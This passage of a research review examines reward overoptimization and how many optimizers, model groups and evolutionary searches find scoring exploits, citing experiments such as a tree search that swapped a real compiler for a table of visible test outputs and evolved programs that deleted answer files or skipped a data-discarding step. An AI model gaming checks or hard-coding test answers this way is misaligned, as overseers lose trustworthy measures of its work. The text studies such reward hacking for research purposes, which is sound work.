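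Kwa and colleagues' result on thresholds and Gui and colleagues' results for the three kinds of error assume that the error is independent of the true value. This assumption describes many exploits poorly. For example, a submission that ends the test run early has a very low true value and a very large error. Gui and colleagues showed that if errors vary most among the worst results, selection can do worse than a random pick even with normally distributed errors. In one simulated case where selection failed, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, because that figure averages over all results, while best-of-n depends on the few at the top.

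The evidence from real reward models is less alarming. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two such models looked mostly light-tailed, even when the researchers searched for token strings with unusually high scores. Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in public sets of model answers covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. Failures were rare and all occurred in programming. But these sets contained only 32 answers per question, so they could not show a downturn that starts with more than 32.

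### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on how the true objective changes as optimization pressure grows. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's responses against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

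In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the gain in gold score. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score climbs and β how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict the gold score up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still fitted well.

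The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. KL grows with the logarithm of n, so if the gold score peaked at the best of 100, it would take about five million candidates to cancel the whole gain.

Reinforcement learning reaches such divergences more easily. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Because it needs more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, comparing the two at equal proxy scores is fairer. In that comparison, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. On this measure, a single optimizer that adapts to its scores did no worse than selection among independent attempts.

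With independent normal errors, the true value always rises with the score, so such errors can't explain the fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then reward answers that are far too long. Kwa and colleagues had a compatible explanation. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they suspected that the errors depended on the true value and that responses with large errors also tended to be bad.

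The experiment is limited evidence about many optimizers because best-of-n chose among single responses from one policy, and separately trained runs may differ much more from one another. The gold model is also itself a reward model, so the experiment would not reveal any flaws it shares with the proxies.

### What later experiments changed

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They trained models of three sizes to summarize online posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the data set. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under the looser constraints, it often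 peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a curve of the best-of-n form did about as well. The difference between the two formulas may therefore be weak evidence about how the methods work. Rafailov and colleagues attributed the problem to missing data. The preference pairs cover only a tiny part of all possible responses, so many different policies fit them equally well, including some that often give responses unlike any in the data.

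Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the true values of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons between responses are available. The gain in true value over an uninformed choice is then at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

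where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit. Since the KL of best-of-n also grows logarithmically, the useful number of candidates grows at most in rough proportion to the number of comparisons. Training more runs against an unchanged reward model eventually adds nothing to the true value that selection can deliver.

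To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to select the best of n responses per prompt, for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy size, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and a line in ln M explained 99.0%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the peaks grow slowly than it is for the exact formula. They obtained similar results with an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweighted the same responses. Because they trained no policy, this version could not produce behaviour missing from the samples.

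In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning against the same proxies. Best-of-n selected from up to 256 responses, a KL divergence of at most 4.5 nats from the original model, while reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps with a KL penalty. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the rise in proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell, which they attribute to the penalty. When a Qwen model was trained against a Qwen-based proxy, formatting such as headings and lists accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain. Best-of-n did not exploit formatting in this way, since it could only choose among responses the model already gave.

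Selection among trained runs can start from a worse position than best-of-n on an untrained model, because training may already have amplified exploits. But selection can act only on differences between the runs. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, three times each, against both a Qwen-based and a Llama-based proxy. With the Qwen-based proxy, both models invented details about nonexistent studies, laws or companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. With the Llama-based proxy, both learned to avoid answering, and left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Each proxy led both models to the same exploit, so keeping the highest-scoring run would not have avoided it.

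## When many optimizers find exploits that one misses

Wang and colleagues' two models learned the same exploit from each proxy, so the second model revealed no additional flaws. Whether a larger group would find more depends on how much its members differ and how often they miss the same flaws.

### The coverage formula

Suppose optimizer i finds a particular exploit with probability qᵢ, independently of the others. All N optimizers miss it with probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_N), so the group finds it with probability

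P = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_N).

The average of P over all of a score's exploits is the group's expected coverage.

If 20 independent optimizers each have a 5% chance of finding an exploit, the group finds it with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one optimizer is certain to find it and the other 19 cannot, the average chance is still 5%, but the group always succeeds. For a given average, differences between optimizers can only raise the group's chance. This is because the probability that they all miss is the product of their individual probabilities of missing, and a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal.

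Modest differences between optimizers hardly matter, though. If ten of them have a 10% chance of finding the exploit and the other ten have none, the group's chance rises only from 64% to 65%. Diversity helps a lot only when at least one optimizer has a high chance.

Shared blind spots reduce a group's coverage. If all 20 optimizers succeed or fail together, the group finds the exploit 5% of the time, the same as one member. In a milder case, every optimizer has a 10% chance of finding each exploit in one half of the set and no chance of finding those in the other half. The average is again 5%, but expected coverage is 44%, and adding more optimizers of this kind could not raise it above 50%.

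| How 20 optimizers share an average chance of 5% | Chance that the group finds an exploit |
|---|---|
| One has 100%, 19 have none | 100% |
| Two have 50%, 18 have none | 75% |
| Ten have 10%, ten have none | 65% |
| All have 5%, independently | 64% |
| All have 10% for half of the exploits and none for the rest | 44% on average |
| All succeed or all fail together | 5% |

A group of optimizers can still be more likely to find an exploit than a single optimizer under the equal-budget rule. Suppose there are N optimizers, and optimizer i finds the exploit with probability pᵢ per attempt. If one randomly picked optimizer makes all B attempts, its average chance of missing the exploit is the arithmetic mean of the N values (1 − pᵢ)^B. If each optimizer makes B/N attempts, the chance that they all miss is the product of the values (1 − pᵢ)^(B/N), which is the geometric mean of the same N numbers.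 A geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean, so dividing the attempts never lowers the average chance of finding the exploit, and raises it whenever the pᵢ differ.

This result compares the group only with a randomly chosen member. Anyone who knew which member was best at finding the exploit could do at least as well as the group by giving that member every attempt. The derivation also leaves out adaptivity, which may favour a single optimizer that learns from all B scores.

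### Programmers who make the same mistakes

Engineers have used the same kind of product to argue for safety through redundancy. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This argument holds only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

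If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programs, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

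Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, have since repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115.

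Switching to a different agent system reduced the overlap only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them.

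Shared failures like these hurt coverage less than they hurt majority voting, because coverage needs only one success. On each of Knight and Leveson's million tests, at least 19 of the 27 programs were right. But each program was right more than 99% of the time. If each optimizer has only a small chance of finding an exploit, they can easily all miss it.

### What newcomers add to a bug hunt

Companies with bug bounty programs pay outsiders to report security flaws, which attracts a large and varied group of searchers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed the rewarded reports from 35 public programs on HackerOne. The number of flaws found grew with the number of participants to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many participants had about 2.1 times as many finds. Individual participants usually stopped finding flaws in a program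 after the first few. The frequency of a participant's k-th find in the same program fell roughly as k^−1.85, which makes a tenth find about 70 times rarer than a first.

Maillart and colleagues conclude that each participant's particular skills uncover a limited number of flaws, and they advise companies to spend more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping proven participants. Their data fit this view but can't establish it. When independent and equally able participants search for a fixed set of flaws, each newcomer finds fewer new flaws on average than the one before, because others have already found some. An exponent above 1 must therefore have another cause. Programs with many participants may also have had more software to search, or participants may have attracted others to the program.

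The drop in individual finds is also ambiguous, because people may have left for other programs where finds were easier. In the study's regressions, each new program that opened in a month was associated with one or two fewer reports at every existing program.

The study also showed that participants earned higher rewards, on average, for flaws they found later in a program. If companies pay more for more severe flaws, a search that goes further also finds worse ones. But companies may also raise rewards to keep people searching.

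### How alike language models are

Hu and colleagues' models learned different exploits from the same reward, but language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures, which suggests that a group of the strongest models may be one of the least diverse.

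Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market that tests the coverage formula. Up to 20 firms ranked applicants with different models, and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have gotten no interviews, but about 20% got none in the simulation. Five or six independent rankings would have gotten interviews for as many applicants as these 20 models did. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates by any standard, just as some exploits may be hard for any optimizer to find.

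For numerical estimates, a standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent estimates. If the errors of N estimates have the same variance and an average correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that made rough estimates of quantities. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

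An effective number calculated for averages can badly understate coverage. One correct model among 30 barely changes the average, but it is enough to cover a question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone who needs legal advice can't tell which model is right, but an optimizer looking for exploits can tell from the score which attempt worked. Even so, the 98.4% is weak evidence of what the models knew, because if the questions had four options each, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

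Open-ended requests have no list of options, which makes them more like a search for exploits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

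Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two responses to the same request look alike on this scale. Of the pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Four fifths of the 750 responses compared time to a river, but the full set included 37 different comparisons, 23 of which appeared fewer than seven times.

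Coverage depends on the rare, atypical responses, so a group whose typical responses are very similar can still find unusual exploits. Many of the rare responses came from five models that offered several metaphors at once. Changing the prompt also reliably made responses more varied, so how a model searches may matter as much as which model is used.

Copies of one model can behave almost identically if they start in the same situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started work on a game together, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different information and run on different models.

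### Language models searching for the same flaws

Security reviews are a closer match to exploit search than quizzes and metaphors, because a reviewer has to find a flaw that nobody has pointed out. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a known security flaw. An agent succeeded only if another language model judged that it had explained the cause of the flaw. The weakest agent found 32.5% of the flaws and the strongest 78.1%. Given the eight agents' success rates, the coverage formula predicts that 0.05 flaws would go unfound by all eight, but the actual number was 23.

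The group still found more flaws than its best member, 242 against 207. But all eight agents together found only one more flaw than the top four. Weaker agents mostly found flaws that stronger ones also found. For instance, GPT-5.6 sol found only four flaws that the newer GPT-6 sol missed, while GPT-6 sol found 58 that GPT-5.6 sol missed.

More attempts of the same kind might not have found the remaining flaws. In 68% of all misses, the agent had reported a problem in the right file but given the wrong mechanism for it. Yang and colleagues also tried a different search procedure, running Claude Opus 5.5 in a program built for security work. It attempted 22 flaws that all eight agents had missed and found six of them. It also cost about ten times as much, so the gain may come from extra effort as well as from the procedure.

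Shared blind spots also distort estimates of E, the total number of exploits. If two independent searches find a and b exploits, with c in common, then E is about ab/c. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common, which gives an estimate of 208. The true number was 265, but someone relying on this estimate would have believed that the search was almost complete.

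In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), 24 model configurations each scanned code twice for security flaws. Together they found 265 confirmed flaws, while the best configuration found 160. Only 38 flaws, or 14%, were found by only one model. The comparison favours the group, which had 48 scans against the best configuration's two. Repetition alone finds more flaws, since a single scan found, on average, only 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two.

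*PROBE* (2026) comes closer to showing what a second model adds once the first has had many attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna searched for bugs on a reference list of those that human maintainers had fixed. Another model's chance of finding a bug was 87% if all nine of Luna's runs had found it, but 5% if none had. If the other model had found the same number of bugs of each type at random, its chance would have been 12% to 17%. Luna's runs also overlapped more with one another than with the human list, by a median factor of 6.3 across bug types. Adding people to a group of models may therefore extend its coverage more than adding another model.

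### A coordinated swarm and independent agents

All the searchers in these comparisons, except perhaps the bounty hunters, worked without seeing one another's results. Anthropic tested whether agents find more software flaws when they share information. A swarm of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects, using a shared forum and following an instruction to review one another's finds. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the projects' core code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview.

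The independent agents found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces), or 3.2 flaws per million tokens. The swarm found 266 while generating 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million, about three times the independent agents' rate. The swarm found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout.

However, the independent agents were told to focus on the core code, and about half of the swarm's flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, the swarm found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Much of the swarm's lead therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look. Some of its agents also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. The experiment changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of sharing information.

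The swarm used four times as many tokens as the independent agents and found more than twelve times as many flaws, but it missed nine of the 21 flaws they found.

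## Evolutionary search and the exploits it has found

The candidates in an evolutionary search are not independent optimizers, because each generation descends from high-scoring members of the last. An exploit that one candidate finds can therefore reach the whole population by inheritance.

### How one inflated score takes over

How fast an exploit spreads depends mainly on parent selection, the step where the search chooses which scored candidates to copy and vary next.

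Suppose candidates leave copies in proportion to their scores, and an exploit scores w times as much as anything else. If a share p of the population uses the exploit, its share in the next generation is

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p),

so the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of w per generation. This is the replicator equation in discrete steps. If w is 2, the descendants of one exploiting candidate among 1,000 make up half the population after ten generations. If the exploit scores a billion times as much as the rest, they make up practically all of it after one.

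Other systems select on rank, so only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the search drops the lower half of the population and replaces each survivor with two copies. The number of candidates with a top-ranked exploit then doubles each generation, and again takes about ten generations to grow from one to 1,000. Ranking prevents a sudden takeover, but it also lets an exploit that slightly inflates the score spread as fast as one that inflates it enormously.

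Variation slows the spread, because altered copies can lose the exploit. If a share m of the copies lose it, a rare exploit grows by a factor of only w(1 − m) per generation. An exploit that doubles the score will die out if more than half of its copies lose it. Behaviours that survive most alterations therefore have an advantage beyond their score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers, describes robots that evolved to drive towards a light. Some got there by spinning. The experimenters found that a very large share of the possible controllers produce spinning, whereas driving more or less straight needs a delicate balance.

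### Islands, novelty search and quality-diversity

Even without exploits, the descendants of an early success can take over a population and crowd out better solutions. Designers have several ways to keep a population varied, and each also changes what happens to an exploit.

The island model splits the population into pools that evolve separately and occasionally copy their best members to their neighbours. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used five islands of at most five programs each in their system Vesper. For 70% of new programs, Vesper picks the parent from the top 20% of an island, which is one program when the island has five. An exploit with the highest score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of the new programs on its island. The islands form a ring and exchange their best programs after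 every 50 new ones. Different islands can hold different exploits for a while, but the highest-scoring one could reach all five within two exchanges.

Novelty search selects the candidates whose outcomes differ most from earlier ones, regardless of score. Inflating the score therefore doesn't earn a candidate more descendants, but an exploit can still spread if its outcome is unusual.

Quality-diversity methods select for both performance and diversity. One such method, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into cells by features the designer chooses and keeps the best candidate in each cell. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the features were the share of time each of a robot's six feet touched the ground, and the search kept the fastest gait for every combination. The researchers expected the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground to stay empty, but the search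 found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

That gait was a legitimate solution, but such an archive can also preserve exploits. If three exploits fall into different cells, the archive can keep all three, along with legitimate solutions in other cells. Selection on the score alone would tend to keep only the highest-scoring exploit. Quality-diversity may therefore increase coverage while limiting how far any one exploit spreads. But it protects a legitimate solution from an exploit only if the chosen features put the two in different cells.

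### Stories from evolutionary computation

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and published 32 stories selected from 90 submissions. In one, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. A cable catches the aircraft, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that slow the cable. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Almost at once, the search produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The top-scoring programs created forces that would have destroyed the aircraft, but the values were too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no force.

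Another story concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files. Every candidate then received a perfect score, including programs that were still broken. The other candidates benefited from the exploit without inheriting it, because they were all scored against the same files.

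Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, first scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most results were real jumpers, but occasionally the search produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures grew into long poles that toppled over and swung their lower end into the air, which raised the score nearly tenfold. Neither exploit appeared every time, so someone who looked at a single result could have missed both.

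The collection cannot show how often evolutionary search finds exploits. Its organizers asked for surprises and picked the best ones, and nobody counted the runs that produced no exploit. Exploits that went unnoticed are also missing. The collection cannot show whether evolution finds more exploits, or worse ones, than a policy gradient does, because nobody ran a policy gradient on the same scores.

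### The Q*bert exploit

One of the stories comes from a published experiment with several runs of the same algorithm. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. Like the strategy of Salimans and colleagues, it updates one central set of weights. Each update moves these weights towards a weighted average of the best 50 of 798 noisy copies. Under the study's formula, the top copy counts for about 8% of the average, however high its score, so a single lucky copy could not make an exploit take over.

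In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. One trained network completed the first level and then kept hopping, apparently at random. Because of a bug, the game did not advance to the second level. The platforms blinked and the score rose to almost a million by the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000. They add that the game's original developers had not known of the bug, though those developers had worked on a different version.

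Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with this strategy and three with their own version of Salimans and colleagues' strategy. They tested each finished network in 30 games that differed only in a short random delay at the start. The table shows the average scores, sorted within each set of three.

| Run | 1970s strategy, 1 hour | 1970s strategy, 5 hours | Salimans and colleagues' strategy, 5 hours |
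|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8,000 | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Lowest | 5,850 | 5,137 | 4,300 |

Only one of the six longer runs has an average high enough to suggest that it found the bug, and none of the three runs had found it after an hour. The network that found it averaged 263,242 over 30 test games, with scores near a million in eight games and ordinary, low scores in the other 22.

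Only one of the three runs found the bug, which is very little evidence about the true chance per run. The 95% interval is about 1% to 91%. If the chance were one in three, ten runs would have a 98% probability of finding the bug at least once. The case does show that a single run can easily miss an exploit worth many times the best score achieved without it.

Researchers who train game-playing networks by reinforcement learning sometimes clip the rewards, which cuts large ones down to a small fixed size. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip rewards when they evolved their networks, and they noticed that the networks concentrated on large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main goal. Clipping in effect changes the score being optimized, so a bug that gives large bonuses is worth less. Their result therefore doesn't show that evolution finds exploits that reinforcement learning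 misses.

The study also found another exploit in Q*bert. The player jumps off the edge when an enemy is close, and the enemy follows and dies. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the points for the kill earn an extra life that replaces the lost one. Lehman and colleagues say a known bug stops the game from counting the lost life. On either account, the player can keep repeating the trick. In two other games, Seaquest and Enduro, most runs settled on similar mediocre strategies, so how much runs differ depends on the game.

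### Language models that rewrite programs

In newer systems, a language model generates the variation by reading a parent program and writing an edit, which the system then tests. A language model can write a working trick several lines long in one step, which random changes rarely do.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the function that scores its programs, but the programs can return output that the function was not written to handle. One user reported a program that defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Before each experiment, a second language model checked the set-up for known weaknesses. This caught many common exploits, but others often appeared during the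 runs, and one user said that apparent progress had often turned out to be cheating. The study is based on interviews and messages and does not report how often exploits occurred.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two failures of their scoring program in detail. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that save memory when a language model reads a long text. Each program decides which part of the model's stored data to keep, and its score depends on how well the model then answers questions. The model scored about 95.7 when nothing was discarded.

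Two runs in a set of four reported scores of 95.6. Each had evolved a program that ranked the data by importance but lacked the few characters of code needed to select only the top of the ranking. Both programs therefore kept all the data, and the scoring program never checked how much they kept. Poudel and colleagues repaired both programs and tested them again with 88% of the data discarded. Despite their identical original scores, one program was fairly good, scoring 68.2 against 69.2 for an established method, and the other was nearly useless, scoring 27.0.

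The second failure came in a longer run with 12 islands and up to 600 programs. After 1,073 steps, its best program had a legitimate score of 90.7. By step 1,264, a program from another lineage had the top score, 95.6, and the search had not kept the legitimate one. The new program was missing the same few characters, this time in code that the researchers had marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce those marks, and its standard instructions to the language model did not mention them.

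This run had both islands and a MAP-Elites archive, but neither preserved the legitimate program. The archive sorted programs by length and by how much their code differed from other programs' code. Deleting a few characters hardly changes either feature, so an exploit can fall in the same cell as its legitimate counterpart and replace it. Extra runs did not add variety either, since the three runs that exploited the scoring program all did so by the same omission. All three used versions of the same language model to write the edits.

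### Keeping exploits out of parent selection

Vesper tries to stop a takeover by having a second language model read each new program. If the model judges that a program exploits the score, Vesper bars that program from becoming a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human solution has a sum of 2.634.

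The filter flagged 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-codex, the stronger of two models, and 16.6% when that model could also look up earlier attempts in a database. It flagged none of the programs written by the weaker model, GPT-5.1-codex-mini. The filter ran on the weaker model and might have missed some exploits, but that model's runs without a filter also produced no impossible scores. Without the filter, the highest recorded score with the stronger model was above 10 billion.

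Yet the filter did not clearly improve the final result. With the stronger model, the best valid score without the filter was 2.636, whether or not the search used the database. With the filter, the best scores were 2.631 and 2.636. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the filter helped the stronger model, but by these scores it tied at best. One possible reason is that the search can reach 2.634 after about a tenth of its budget, perhaps before an exploit has spread. The filter also used part of the budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. With only two runs per setting, small effects in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

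### Longer searches against the same score

If exploits accumulate because programs inherit them from earlier versions, they should become more common as a search goes on. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a study that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) later reprinted in *SpecBench*, measured this with three language models that repeatedly edited programs. Each search grew a tree of program versions over 100 steps and used a visible score to choose which to develop further.

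One set of tasks, from KernelBench, was to write faster versions of small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was a program's speed on its own, and the true objective was the speed of training a whole neural network that contained it. The other tasks, from ALE-Bench, included scheduling and packing problems. Their visible score used a few test cases, and their true objective used the full hidden set. The visible score improved but the true objective did not in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones.

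On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. This gap is reported in the study's abstract as the percentage of reward hacking, which is accurate if every real improvement also shows up in the visible score.

These reward hacking figures include deliberate tricks, but also small programs that really are faster but make no difference to the whole network, and methods that happen to suit the few visible test cases. The study measures how iterative search changes with the number of steps, and doesn't vary population size or the number of independent searches. More steps mean more attempts, and later attempts build on earlier successes, so the rise can't be attributed to either cause alone.

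*SpecBench* comes closer to testing how the shape of the search affects reward hacking. Its 30 tasks ask for whole systems, such as a database or a compiler. Visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests check them in combination. Zhao and colleagues compared a search that branches into a tree with two that refine a single line of versions. Branching had no consistent effect on reward hacking. With the coding agent Claude Code, the pass rate on visible tests was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points above the pass rate on hidden tests under all three methods. The tree search had the best hidden-test results with the agent Codex, but the largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates with the agent OpenCode.

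One of the tree searches discarded a better solution for one that scored higher on the visible tests. It had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The later version that replaced it contained only a table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Selection can also reduce reward hacking if it uses a score that the candidates don't see. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, evolved the code of an agent that improves programs. The agent saw one set of scores for its work, and the outer search kept a new version only if it did better on a hidden set. Over 100 versions, the search accepted seven improvements. The researchers then tested three of the agents on KernelBench tasks not used in selection.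 The first agent hacked the reward in 21 of 38 cases (55%), and the last did so in 12 (32%). The last agent's instructions included a reminder that hidden data would decide the score, but the researchers could not tell which changes had lowered the rate. The sample is also small, and both agents come from a single run of the outer search.

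## Experiments comparing population search with reinforcement learning on the same score

Two studies have run both population search and reinforcement learning on language models, using the same score and the same number of attempts for each method. In the first, reinforcement learning found more exploits than population search on real rules but not on invented ones. In the second, reinforcement learning sometimes found an exploit that an evolution strategy did not.

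### The SocioHack benchmark

Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. An exploit here is a loophole, meaning a plan that complies with the rules as written but defeats their purpose. The 32 historical systems are real regulations with their closed loopholes restored. In one, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. A known loophole is hidden-city ticketing, where the traveller books a cheaper flight that connects through the destination and skips the last leg. Another 20 systems, called synthetic, contain loopholes that a language model planted and human annotators checked. The 20 fictional systems are the synthetic ones rewritten into invented worlds, such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, with the same constraints, rewards and loopholes.

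Reinforcement learning on a rule system runs for ten rounds. In each round, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the rules and a list of outcomes that earn or cost points, then writes six plans. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects and adds up the points. Qwen sees neither the list of actions nor the rules that govern their effects. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, Gemini writes a new rule (a patch) to close it, and Qwen sees the patch from the next round on.

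After each round, a policy-gradient step updates Qwen's weights. A plan that violates a patch gets a reward of zero. The other plans get a reward that depends on their rank within the round, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.

The patches make this unlike an ordinary policy-gradient run, in which a successful exploit keeps earning reward and crowds out the others. In SocioHack, an exploit stops earning reward soon after the model finds it, so the model has to look for another. The benchmark therefore measures how many exploits a method can find in succession, not which one the model would settle on without patches.

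Three other methods had the same budget of 60 plans per system but did not update Qwen's weights. Best-of-n generated all 60 plans in one pass and received no patches. It was credited with loopholes in any of its plans, not just the highest-scoring one. Iterative prompting, like reinforcement learning, worked in rounds and received a growing list of patches. EvoPrompt, the population search, started from plans generated by best-of-n. It repeatedly picked two plans, favouring those with high scores, used a language model to combine and alter them, and kept the highest-scoring plans.

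### Results on real and invented rules

The table shows recall, the share of known loopholes that at least one of a method's plans exploited.

| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
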